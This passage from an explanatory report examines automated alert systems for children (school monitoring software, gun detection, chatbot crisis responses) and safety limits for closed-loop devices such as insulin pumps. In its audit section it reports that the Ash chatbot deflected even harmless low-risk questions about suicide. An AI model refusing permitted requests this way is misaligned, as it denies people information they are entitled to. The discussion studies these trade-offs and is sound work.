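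Alerts also create a store of private information. While reporting on Vancouver, the journalists asked for records and received almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents by mistake. The files had no password, and anyone with the link could read them, according to a summary of the findings in The Independent. Newsday reports that at least six pupils in the released records had written about being gay, transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria, and that the alerts may have revealed this to school officials. Even an alert that correctly identifies a pupil's distress can expose something the pupil had chosen not to tell any adult.

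### When the adult response is the police

In August 2023, classmates at a Tennessee middle school teased a 13-year-old girl about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. She sent it through a chat function tied to her school email, and the monitoring software Gaggle flagged it. Police arrested her before the morning was over. Her family said that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight, and that her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

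Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the AP that the school had not used the software as intended and that the message should have been "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. An adult reviewer offers a child little protection if the law discourages that adult from dismissing a threat made as a joke. In a state without such a law, the same software might have led only to a talk with a teacher.

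Sometimes the school plays no part in the decision. Lurye also describes a Florida girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's detection software picked up the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

Alerts about suicide can bring in the police too. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities have a person examined against their will if they may harm themselves or others. Some of these cases may have involved a child who would otherwise have died, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says that many children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging. The district's count doesn't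 show how many of the children were in immediate danger, or how they fared afterwards.

### The Baltimore County case

Omnilert, a Virginia company, makes software that searches security-camera images for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland connected it to more than 7,000 cameras. When the software finds a likely gun, Omnilert's monitoring staff check the image before passing it to the school system, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The district's safety officials then either cancel the alert or validate it and notify the police.

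On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, eating Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline below.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
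| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, ordered him to the ground, and handcuffed and searched him. They found the Doritos bag. Allen and three friends allege in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that officers forced all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Body camera footage, described in WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, shows that some officers came to doubt the alert.

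The human review had partly worked. Omnilert's staff passed on a false alarm, but three trained officials rejected it within two minutes. Police came because the principal acted on the original alert 11 minutes after the officials cancelled it. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported its findings.

The alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The district sent alerts to principals just to keep them informed, and expected them to leave the decision to the safety office. But a principal who sees a picture of a possible gunman at the school will naturally want to act. The Kenwood principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the text announcing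 the cancellation. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

The safety office correctly closed its own loop, in the sense used earlier, by cancelling the alert in Omnilert's system. But that could not stop the principal's phone call, which formed a second, informal loop. The report also became more certain as people passed it on. The software had detected an object that might be a gun, but officers arrived expecting a person with a weapon.

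The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, viewing alerts in Omnilert's app so that everyone sees them in the same format, and holding training twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but it could not produce attendance records. It has since retrained them. Better training would help, but a system that sends frightening images to people with no role in the decision will still depend on every one of them not to act on those images.

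### How accurate was the gun detector?

The inspector general's figures do not quite support the lawsuit's allegation that more than 99% of alerts in the district's schools were false positives. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. Matthews points out that some of the other forwarded alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so an alert that did not need the police was not always a mistake.

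Even so, the figures show that the software's first guess should rarely lead to police action. If both percentages cover the same period, about 40 of every 1,000 flagged objects reached the district, and fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects warranted a call to the police. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the Kenwood alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. One wrong alert cannot prove that the scores are badly calibrated, but a 90% score from such a system should not reassure anyone deciding whether to send armed officers.

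People disagree about whether race played a part. Allen and his three friends are Black. The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias", on the grounds that it detects objects and does not use information about race or gender. That does not rule out bias, because a model can make more errors for one group without using race as an input, for instance if its training images showed few dark-skinned hands. Comparing false-alert rates between groups would be a better test. Allen's grandfather suggested that the principal might not have called anyone if the boys had been white, which no test of the software could settle.

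The same product has also failed to warn. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow pupil at Antioch High School in Nashville and then himself. Omnilert's system was running that day but issued no alert before the shooting began, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. The company has said that the gunman was not close enough to the cameras. An injured pupil is suing the company. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, a false alarm at Parkville High, another Baltimore County school, led staff to move pupils while police searched the building, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. With a lower detection threshold, the system might have detected the Nashville gun, if it was visible to a camera, but there would also be more searches like the one at Parkville.

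### Chatbots that react to distress

A chatbot can respond to a child's distress in the conversation, before any adult is involved. Its possible responses differ mainly in who else learns what the child wrote.

| Response | Who else learns of it | Likely cost if the child was not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Show a crisis line | Nobody | Irritation, or a feeling of being brushed off |
| Switch to a more careful model | Nobody | A slower or more guarded answer |
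| Alert a parent or trusted contact | The contact, and often company reviewers | Lost privacy, and possible trouble at home |
| Report to the police | Company reviewers and the police | A frightening visit or an arrest |

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to slower reasoning models and introduced parental controls, which let parents link their accounts to their teenagers'. If the system detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI accepted that some of these alerts would be false but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. It said it was still working out when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent. In August it had said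 it was exploring letting users name a trusted contact in advance.

Other companies chose differently. In December 2025 Anthropic described a small model that scans conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for signs of suicide or self-harm and displays a banner with local helplines. Anthropic requires users to be 18 or over, so it has no parental alert. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. Companies change these features often, so parents may need to check the current settings.

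Human reviewers matter because few of the users a chatbot scans are in distress. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the rate is the same among 100,000 teenagers, and a detector catches 90% of those who show such signs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a week it would flag 135 teenagers correctly and almost 1,000 wrongly. Showing them all a helpline banner would do little harm, but messaging all their parents without review would needlessly alarm about seven families for every one that needed the message.

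Parental alerts also depend on the parent to help. Parents can usually be expected to do so, but some teenagers confide in a chatbot because a parent is violent or would reject them for being gay. A reviewer who reads only the conversation may not be able to tell when this is the case.

Software also misses risky cases. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, cite a 2025 test of moderation systems on conversations between young people and AI, in which even the best system missed about one in three risky exchanges. They also cite an evaluation of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and referred the user to support in only 10%. The crises were scripted, and newer chatbots may do better.

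Deciding whether to call the police is especially difficult for a chatbot company, which knows far less about the user than a school does. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families sued OpenAI for failing to report the shooter. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes the lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". In September, people who had been present at the shooting, including students, filed thirty more complaints (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). If the allegation is correct, detection worked and the mistake was in how people responded, as at Kenwood, although there the mistake was calling the police rather than failing to call them.

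### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest audits of how a mental-health chatbot, Ash, responds to suicide risk and self-harm in actual use. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash.

Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot is trained to give crisis resources, such as the US helpline 988, when a user seems to be at risk. A separate classifier scans the messages for suicide risk and self-harm. The audit measured how often both missed a user at risk.

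The researchers drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. Another language model read each conversation four times and flagged those that seemed to contain suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A September conversation counted if it was flagged at least once, and a December conversation if it was flagged at least three times. Clinicians then read the flagged conversations that Ash's classifier had missed.

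| Step | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as real risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed. The other three involved self-harm without clear suicidal intent. Stamatis and colleagues divide these three by the 800 flagged conversations to get a failure rate of 0.38%.

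Dividing by all 800 flagged conversations understates the failure rate, because clinicians found no real risk in 264 of them. At most 536 were real cases, counting the 80 confirmed ones and all 456 that the classifier caught. If all 536 were real, the failure rate is 0.56%. If only the 80 confirmed cases were real, it is 3.75%. The second safeguard matters because the classifier on its own missed at least 15% of the real cases that the judge found.

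The judge could also have missed cases. To check this, clinicians read 600 conversations picked at random from the 20,000, without knowing how the system had labelled them. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each.

The audit observed no false negatives, and its "0.50%" false-negative rate is the highest rate that the sample makes plausible. When a sample contains no failures, a rule of thumb called the rule of three puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at 3 divided by the sample size, which here is 3/600, or 0.5%.

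The audit's false-negative rate is also a share of all conversations, most of which involved no risk, whereas the term normally means the share of real cases that a system misses. Only about 1% of the sampled conversations contained a real case, so if Ash failed in 0.5% of all conversations, it would be failing about half of the users at risk. Even a chatbot that never offered help would score only about 1% on this measure. The sample contained just six real cases, too few to rule out that Ash misses up to 46% of such cases. The larger part of the audit makes such a high rate very unlikely, but that part relies on the judge to find the cases.

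Some users are hard for any such system to detect. One invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. The classifier did not respond to later messages that contained only the code.

The audit also measured whether crisis resources appeared, not whether users were safer. In one of the three failures, the chatbot calmed a user who wanted to self-harm but gave no helpline, and the user later wrote that the urge had passed. A user who saw a helpline number and closed the app would count as a success.

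Ash's caution also has a drawback. In a separate test, Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to Ash and six general-purpose models. Ash directly answered none of the questions that clinicians rated high risk, whereas GPT-5.1 directly answered 79% of them. But Ash directly answered only 5% of the lowest-risk questions, which the three GPT-5 models always answered. A worried friend who asks a harmless factual question deserves an answer, and may stop asking if the chatbot keeps deflecting.

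### Does one missed suicide outweigh many false alarms?

Vendors and many schools argue that monitoring software helps children. Patterson compares leaving children unmonitored online to "a digital playground without fences or recess monitors". Officials in Lawrence say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school board member there defended the monitoring as a trade-off "for the greater good". A counsellor in Vancouver said that even a less serious alert gave her a chance to meet a pupil she might not otherwise have met.

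Critics reply that false alarms harm children. One Lawrence pupil said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology says monitoring has made police access to pupils' lives routine, even in their homes. Critics also worry that pupils will stop asking for help. A pupil who learns that writing about depression gets them sent to the principal's office has a good reason to write about it somewhere else, or to tell nobody. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate reported that a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to their family, and another pupil was concerned about losing trust in teachers. The school board stopped using Gaggle.

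The vendors' argument is strongest when the response is mild. If a false alarm means a five-minute talk with a kind counsellor, a school could reasonably accept hundreds of them to prevent one death. The argument is much weaker when the response is an arrest or a forced examination, because the threshold for acting rises with the harm of a mistake. A school therefore has to consider the software's accuracy and also decide who receives the alerts and what they may do. Tennessee's law and Baltimore's list of 15 recipients mattered at least as much as the models did.

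The errors affect some groups more than others. The Conversation's *Protecting the vulnerable, or automating harm?* (2025), by a social worker who is helping to develop a camera that detects violence, cites research in which language software wrongly classed African American English as aggressive up to 62% more often than Standard American English. Education Week's *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025) objects to testing unproven security tools in schools, especially those serving Black and Latino pupils. Pupils who have only a school laptop are probably also easier to monitor than classmates with their own device.

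False alarms also burden the adults who are meant to help. In a trial described in The Conversation, cameras in two Australian care homes produced more than 12,000 false alerts in a year, or about 16 a day in each home. The alerts overwhelmed staff, and the system still missed at least one real incident. A school with one counsellor could face the same problem, since checking flagged homework would leave the counsellor less time for pupils who asked for an appointment.

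Schools and companies have reason to prefer too many alerts to too few, because a missed shooting or suicide can bring a lawsuit and national news coverage, while a needless talk in the principal's office rarely does. The Baltimore and Lawrence lawsuits may change that incentive. The four Maryland teenagers want a court to bar the district from using Omnilert until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*.

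Neither side has good evidence on outcomes. A 2023 study by the research institute RAND found little evidence of either the benefits or the risks of monitoring pupils for suicide risk. Accounts of lives saved come mostly from vendors and schools, and nobody can know what a particular pupil would have done without the alert. In a review of 100 studies on young people and AI, Saha and colleagues also found that researchers had tested few of the proposed safeguards, and that the tests often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm.

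A single district could not tell from its own numbers whether monitoring software prevents suicides. Suppose a district of 100,000 pupils averages six suicides a year, buys the software and has three the next year. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, the district would have three or fewer suicides in about one year out of seven.

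## How can the corrective action be kept within safe limits?

Designers can limit what an automatic system does even when nobody fully understands the model behind it. They can put a simple program between the model and the device to trim or block any action outside fixed limits. For example, the program could stop a wristband from vibrating more than four times an hour, however bad the model's predictions were. These limits mainly protect the pupil from too much action. They do not improve the predictions or help a pupil who needed help and got none.

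### A simple layer around a complex model

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an insulin system built on this plan. A neural network, too complex for anyone to check line by line, forecasts meals and proposes doses. A much simpler program calculates how much insulin the person needs now, using only glucose readings and past doses. Every five minutes, the system adds up how far the network's doses have differed from the simple program's over the past three hours. If the network's doses have exceeded the simple program's by more than three hours' worth of background insulin, the system reduces them.

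The limit works because all correct dosing methods deliver about the same total over a long enough period and differ mainly in timing. If the network predicts a meal that the person doesn't eat, they have received some insulin early, and the body keeps releasing glucose that uses it up over the next three hours. Glucose may still go low, but the limit restricts the size of the mistake.

The researchers tested the limit on 21 simulated patients, including children. They also gave the system a sabotaged network whose output was ten times the right dose.

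| Who sets the dose | Time in range, no limit | Time in range, with limit |
|---|---|---|
| Good network | 88% | 87% |
| Network requesting ten times the dose | 0% | 78% |
| Simple program alone | 82% | Not applicable |

The sabotaged network would probably have killed the patients without the limit, but with it they did almost as well as under the simple program. The limit reduced the good network's performance only slightly on average, but in simulated adolescents it removed most of the network's advantage, cutting time in range from 85.2% to 82.4%, compared with 82.0% for the simple program. Only one real person has used the full system to dose insulin, so there is little evidence from outside the simulator.

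The protective layer has to be small enough to check. In OpenAPS, an open-source insulin system, the core dosing function has 1,192 lines of code and 90 branching points. Venugopalan and colleagues wrote theirs in 25 lines and checked it with mathematical proof. In the process, they found nine bugs in their software, all in seemingly minor parts such as user settings. A similar mistake might load one pupil's limits onto another's wristband.

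A limit also has to apply to what the device delivers, because later software can change a safe command. If the program that controls the pump sends a 3-unit command twice, the patient gets 6 units. The team attached a pump to a stuffed toy, altered the control program to add, drop and change commands, and found that their layer caught every alteration.

### From insulin limits to vibration limits

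The FDA guidance on closed-loop devices lists safety features for manufacturers to consider, and most of them have a counterpart in systems that intervene in behaviour. The counterparts in the wristband column below are suggestions.

| Safety feature | Insulin or oxygen | Vibrating wristband |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for starting | Fresh sensor readings and a record of recent doses | Right pupil, snug strap, recent resting pulse, named adult on duty |
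| Conditions for leaving automatic mode | Sensor lost or readings implausible | Poor signal, band removed, or pupil repeatedly worse after vibrations |
| Upper and lower limits | Maximum dose; oxygen never below 21% | Maximum strength and length; permitted hours of the day |
| Limit on rate of change | Dose rises in steps | Strength rises one level at a time; minimum gap between vibrations |
| Limit on total delivered | Includes insulin that has not yet acted | Includes vibrations whose effect has not yet appeared |
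| Fallback mode | Preset dose or manual control | Stop and tell the teacher |
| Alarms | Dose stuck at its maximum | Limit reached while the model still requests more |
| Logs | Doses, changes of mode, staff actions | Vibrations requested and felt, limits applied, refusals |

If the band leaves automatic mode whenever the signal is poor and resumes as soon as the signal improves, a loose strap could switch the mode on and off all morning. The band might instead wait for five minutes of good readings before resuming. When it leaves automatic mode, the teacher also needs to know why, and how often the band has vibrated that day.

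Alarms alert an adult when a limit has stopped the system from doing its job. The FDA gives the example of a device that has delivered its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target. The equivalent for the wristband is that it has reached its vibration limit while the model still predicts distress.

Logs let investigators work out what went wrong, but a minute-by-minute record of a child's distress is sensitive. The unprotected school files in Vancouver show the risk of keeping more of that record than an investigation would need.

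Manufacturers of closed-loop medical devices can also follow IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard to which the FDA refers them for fallback modes, alarms and logs. It covers the development of a closed-loop controller from analysis and design to testing. According to *IEC 60601-1-10* (2007), a summary by IECEE, the conformity-testing arm of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the standard applies to adaptive and neural-network controllers as well as simpler ones. In its introduction to the current edition, the IEC (2020) warns that classical software validation can be insufficient to keep risks acceptable under all clinical conditions. Like the FDA guidance, the standard deals with controlling bodily quantities, so the maker of a distress band could use its methods but would find no vibration limits in it.

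Insulin limits can be based on how much insulin a patient uses in a day, but no comparable figure exists for vibrations. Evidence from human carers does not transfer directly either. The FDA notes that if a study adjusted a drug infusion once an hour, its results may not hold for a machine that adjusts it more often. Similarly, a teacher's tap on the shoulder twice a lesson may help a pupil, but the benefit may not hold for a band that could give sixty prompts in the same time. A careful school would begin with a few weak vibrations while the pupil is calm, watch for signs of refusal, and set the limits below anything the pupil seems to dislike.

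### How the limits combine

Several limits can apply at once, and the safest simple rule is to obey the strictest:

delivered action = the smallest of (the model's request, the absolute cap, the last action + the permitted step, the remaining budget)

In this invented insulin example, which nobody should use for dosing, the model requests 3.0 units.

| Limit | Calculation | Most it allows |
|---|---|---|
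| Model's request | | 3.0 units |
| Absolute cap | | 2.0 units |
| Last dose plus permitted step | 0.9 + 0.6 | 1.5 units |
| Remaining budget | 2.5 in total − 1.5 still active | 1.0 unit |

The pump delivers 1.0 unit. If the model's recommended dose is again 3.0 units five minutes later, and 0.1 units of the active insulin have worn off, the pump delivers 0.1 units. A cap on single doses alone would be far weaker, since maximum doses every five minutes could add up to 24 units in an hour.

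The same rule works for vibrations with strengths from 0 to 5. Suppose the model outputs strength 4, but the cap is 3. The last vibration was strength 1 and strength may rise by only one level at a time, so the next can be at most 2. Strengths may add up to at most 6 in any half-hour, and the band has used 5, which leaves 1. The band therefore vibrates at strength 1, the lowest of the four values. Before calculating the strength, the band should check that the minimum gap has passed and that vibration is allowed at this time of day. A designer could also let the system choose at random among the actions that pass these checks.

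Real insulin controllers use similar formulas. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* sets the daytime cap at four times the patient's background rate. A separate limit on insulin above the background rate is the estimated amount needed to bring glucose down to a reference level, minus the insulin still active. If a patient is 90 mg/dL above that level and one unit lowers her glucose by 45 mg/dL, she needs 2.0 units. With 1.5 units still active, the controller may give 0.5 units on top of the background rate under this limit. When the active insulin already covers the need, the controller may still give the background rate, because the patient needs some insulin all the time.

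A fixed budget can also be wrong for the situation. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to adjust the limit on active insulin in real time, with separate strategies for fasting and for the hours after a meal. A pupil might likewise tolerate more vibrations in the playground than in a silent exam. But each adjustment makes the layer harder to check, and if a model makes the adjustment, the layer no longer protects against that model's mistakes.

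The smallest-of rule only prevents the output from being too high. It can always return zero, which is fine for a vibration but would be fatal if a device gave a baby gas with 0% oxygen. An oxygen controller therefore also needs a minimum, and the FDA's example is 21%, the share of oxygen in ordinary air. The permitted step should limit only increases for a wristband, which should be able to stop at once, but it should also limit decreases for oxygen, because a sudden cut could harm a baby as much as a sudden rise.

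The rule also doesn't help when a faulty sensor makes the system do too little. In the earlier example of the boy whose sensor read half his true glucose, the pump withheld insulin he needed, and all of these limits would have allowed that. A limit on how long the pump may withhold insulin without a finger-prick test would have been more useful.

### Shields and safety filters

Fixed caps do not adjust to the person's current state. A dose of 1.0 unit may be harmless at breakfast but dangerous before a football match. Engineers have developed layers that forecast the effect of each action and block any that could cause harm. Control engineers call such a layer a safety filter, and researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, often call it a shield.

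*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield built from a precise statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield can give the learning program a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the chosen action and replace it if necessary. It is supposed to interfere only when an action could endanger safety.

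The shield has to act early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The delay is much longer with insulin. A dose keeps working for hours and the pump cannot remove it, so by the time glucose falls to 70 mg/dL, it is too late to withhold the dose that caused the fall.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides a safety filter into three parts: a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a method of intervening when an action fails the check. The filter allows an action only if the fallback could still keep the person safe afterwards. If the fallback can keep the person safe at the start and the filter checks every step, the fallback will remain able to do so. This guarantee does not apply if the person is already outside the safe region. For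 example, a child who has just received a large accidental overdose of insulin needs sugar, and filtering later doses is not a substitute.

Filters differ in how strongly they intervene. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes some that switch completely to a backup controller and others that change the requested action as little as possible. If the requested dose is 3.0 units, the first kind might return to a preset background rate, while the second might reduce the dose to 1.0. Adjusting the action usually preserves more of the benefit, but it is not possible for all-or-nothing actions such as calling a parent.

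One common kind of filter, a control barrier function, uses a number *b* that is positive when the person is safe and zero at the boundary. For low glucose, *b* could be glucose minus 70. The filter then requires that

rate of change of *b* ≥ −*k* × *b*

where *k* is a constant chosen by the designer. With *k* at 0.02 per minute, glucose may fall by 1.2 mg/dL a minute when it is 130, but by only 0.2 when it is 80, and at 70 it may not fall at all. Because insulin acts slowly, a real filter has to apply such a rule to forecast glucose, so it depends on a model of the patient.

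### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) makes this dependence clear. Suppose that, with a given probability, a glucose forecast is never more than 10 mg/dL too high over its whole horizon. If the shield permits only doses for which forecast glucose stays at 80 mg/dL or above, the 10 mg/dL margin covers that error, so real glucose stays at 70 mg/dL or above with at least the same probability.

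If the forecast is 25 too high because the child has started running or the sensor is wrong, a dose permitted with a forecast low of 82 could take glucose down to 57. The proof, though correct, would not cover this case because its assumption would be false. The guarantee also applies to each decision separately, so at 99% per decision and one decision every five minutes, it would allow nearly three failures a day.

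The tested shield is also less strict than the one in the theorem. It makes risky actions less likely but does not rule them out, and it stops forecasting when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. The system then relies on the unshielded controller until glucose falls below 60, when the shield blocks insulin and calls for sugar.

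Designers can learn the model from data instead of assuming it, but errors in the learned model weaken the guarantee. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by planning for every model in a range that probably contains the true one, so safety holds with high confidence instead of certainty. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that a filter needs up-to-date estimates of the state, justified limits on their error, and a fallback for when it can't find a safe action. The survey also warns that a model may be wrong even though its recent errors have been small. For example, a model of a pupil's pulse could predict accurately during weeks of quiet lessons and then fail during a fire drill.

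The weakest part of a safety filter for behaviour is its model of the person. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes a filter that tests each output of an AI system against pessimistic predictions of how a person might respond. Applied to the wristband, a pessimistic model would include a pupil who panics at any vibration, so the filter would never let the band vibrate. A more optimistic model would permit vibrations but might be wrong about the pupil wearing the band. No study has produced a validated model of how a particular autistic child responds to a prompt.

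A wristband's maker can therefore guarantee how the device behaves, such as never vibrating more than four times an hour, but cannot guarantee that the pupil will stay calm. The maker could still add a check on the vibrations' effect. Venugopalan and colleagues do this for insulin by comparing the actual change in glucose with the expected one. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, the system stops giving insulin. If the mismatch lasts more than two hours, the system alerts the person and switches to manual control. Similarly, a band could stop for the day if the pupil's readings got worse after three vibrations in a row. Something other than the band might be the cause, but the pupil would lose little if the band stopped.

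Even this check depends on the sensor. If the boy's faulty sensor showed a steep fall in his glucose that was not happening, the same rule would stop his insulin, though he would get an alert after two hours.

### Recent tests on insulin control

Researchers have tested several of these layers on simulated patients, and the results are mixed.

*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) proves that its controller keeps a patient's glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The proof assumes that a simple three-variable model describes the body, and that the patient's physiology, meal sizes and errors in estimating the patient's state all stay within known bounds. In 300 simulations based on that model, glucose stayed in range 100% of the time.

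The researchers then tried the controller on a more realistic simulator with 13 changing quantities. With three meals a day, six simulated patients averaged 93.4% of the time in range. Their glucose was too high for the rest, about an hour and a half a day, and never too low. Most families would be happy with that result, but the proof guaranteed 100%, and that guarantee did not hold once the model of the body changed. A real child's body also differs from the simulator, so the guarantee may not hold there either.

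Kwon and colleagues studied how safety carries over to new patients. They trained eight learning methods, all designed to respect safety constraints, on one simulated patient per group, then tested them on nine others. Seven of the eight lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range. Training on a single patient is an unusually hard test, so a commercial system would probably lose less. Still, satisfying the constraints on one patient did not reliably keep other patients safe.

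Adding the forecasting shield recovered part of the loss. In type 1 diabetes, it raised time in range by an average of 4.5 points across the eight methods, and by up to 8 points. But in some patients with type 2 diabetes and no pump, glucose swung more widely with the shield than without it.

A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse, because rules that were reasonable alone could work against each other. For example, a large correction for high glucose caused a low, the shield then recommended food, and glucose shot up again. When the underlying controller was very poor, the fixed rules sometimes did better than the forecasting shield, because the forecasting shield could only adjust what the controller proposed.

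*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) uses a language model to set insulin doses. The model also explains each dose, but Sarkar does not treat a fluent explanation as evidence of safety. A fixed layer caps active insulin and blocks extra doses when glucose is below about 100 mg/dL and falling quickly. If the explanation contradicts the dose, the system returns to a preset background insulin rate and calls for human help.

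Even with the layer in place, the better of two language models had a failure rate of about 1.5% in simulated adolescents, where failure meant glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL. A standard dosing method had no failures and kept glucose in range 70% of the time, compared with 64% for the language model. The standard method had an advantage, because it received information about meals that the language models did not. Even so, capping insulin does not guarantee safe glucose, because the cap cannot add sugar when glucose is falling or extra insulin when a dose was too small.

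### Why doing nothing is not always safe

A system needs a fallback mode for when it detects a fault. Whether it can safely switch off depends on what happens to the person without the corrective action.

| Automatic action | If the system simply stops | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | The pupil loses a prompt | Stop and tell the teacher |
| Insulin | Ketones can build up within hours | Preset background dose unless glucose is low, and an alert |
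| Oxygen for a newborn | Saturation may fall within minutes or less | Hold a level chosen by staff and sound an alarm |
| Suicide alert | A message from a child in danger may go unread | Tell named staff that monitoring has failed, and send waiting items to another reviewer |

When the intervention is a vibration, stopping it is nearly always right, because the pupil has practised the calming routine and may use it without a prompt, and the teacher is in the room. But the teacher needs to know that the vibrations have stopped, and may have to watch the pupil more closely.

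Venugopalan and colleagues note that too much insulin can kill in hours and too little in days. Trial protocols guard against both errors. In *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, a protocol for children and adolescents, the pump returns to the child's preprogrammed insulin within 30 minutes if it loses contact with the sensor or the phone. If the control device loses contact with the pump but glucose readings are still available, the pump can suspend insulin when glucose is low. *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, a similar protocol for young people and adults, explains that the 30-minute return limits the risk of both too much and too little insulin. Without it, the pump might keep following an old instruction to give a large dose or none.

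The preprogrammed dose gives an adult time to respond, but it is not safe indefinitely, since a child who has been swimming may need less. The FDA therefore asks designers to consider how quickly the user can react and whether the user has the access and training to take over. A fallback that is safe for only 20 minutes is inadequate if a parent needs 40 minutes to reach the school.

Suicide alerts need a different safeguard against software failure. If the software crashes overnight, staff see no alerts and could assume that no child is at risk. The software should therefore send staff a regular message confirming that it is running, so that a missing message reveals the fault. Limiting the number of alerts is also unsuitable. A cap of four vibrations an hour spares a pupil some annoyance, but the same cap on suicide alerts could suppress an alert about a fifth child. It is safer to limit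 the kind of action the software can take, so that it can notify a counsellor but cannot send the police by itself.

When nobody at the school answers, Gaggle contacts the police. This may save a child in immediate danger, but it makes the response more drastic even though the evidence of danger is no stronger. Calling a second and third trained adult first would reduce the number of police visits.

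A fallback should also work without the part that has failed. In the GlucOS project, low-glucose warnings at first came from a separate app that relied on the internet, so a participant who lost the connection while canoeing could not get them. The team then moved the warnings into the core program on the phone, although this gave them slightly more code to check. A school wristband that sends fault alerts to the teacher over the school's wireless network would have the same weakness. A light or sound on the teacher's own receiver, triggered when the band's signal disappears, would still work when the network is down.

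## Should the same prediction always trigger the same correction?

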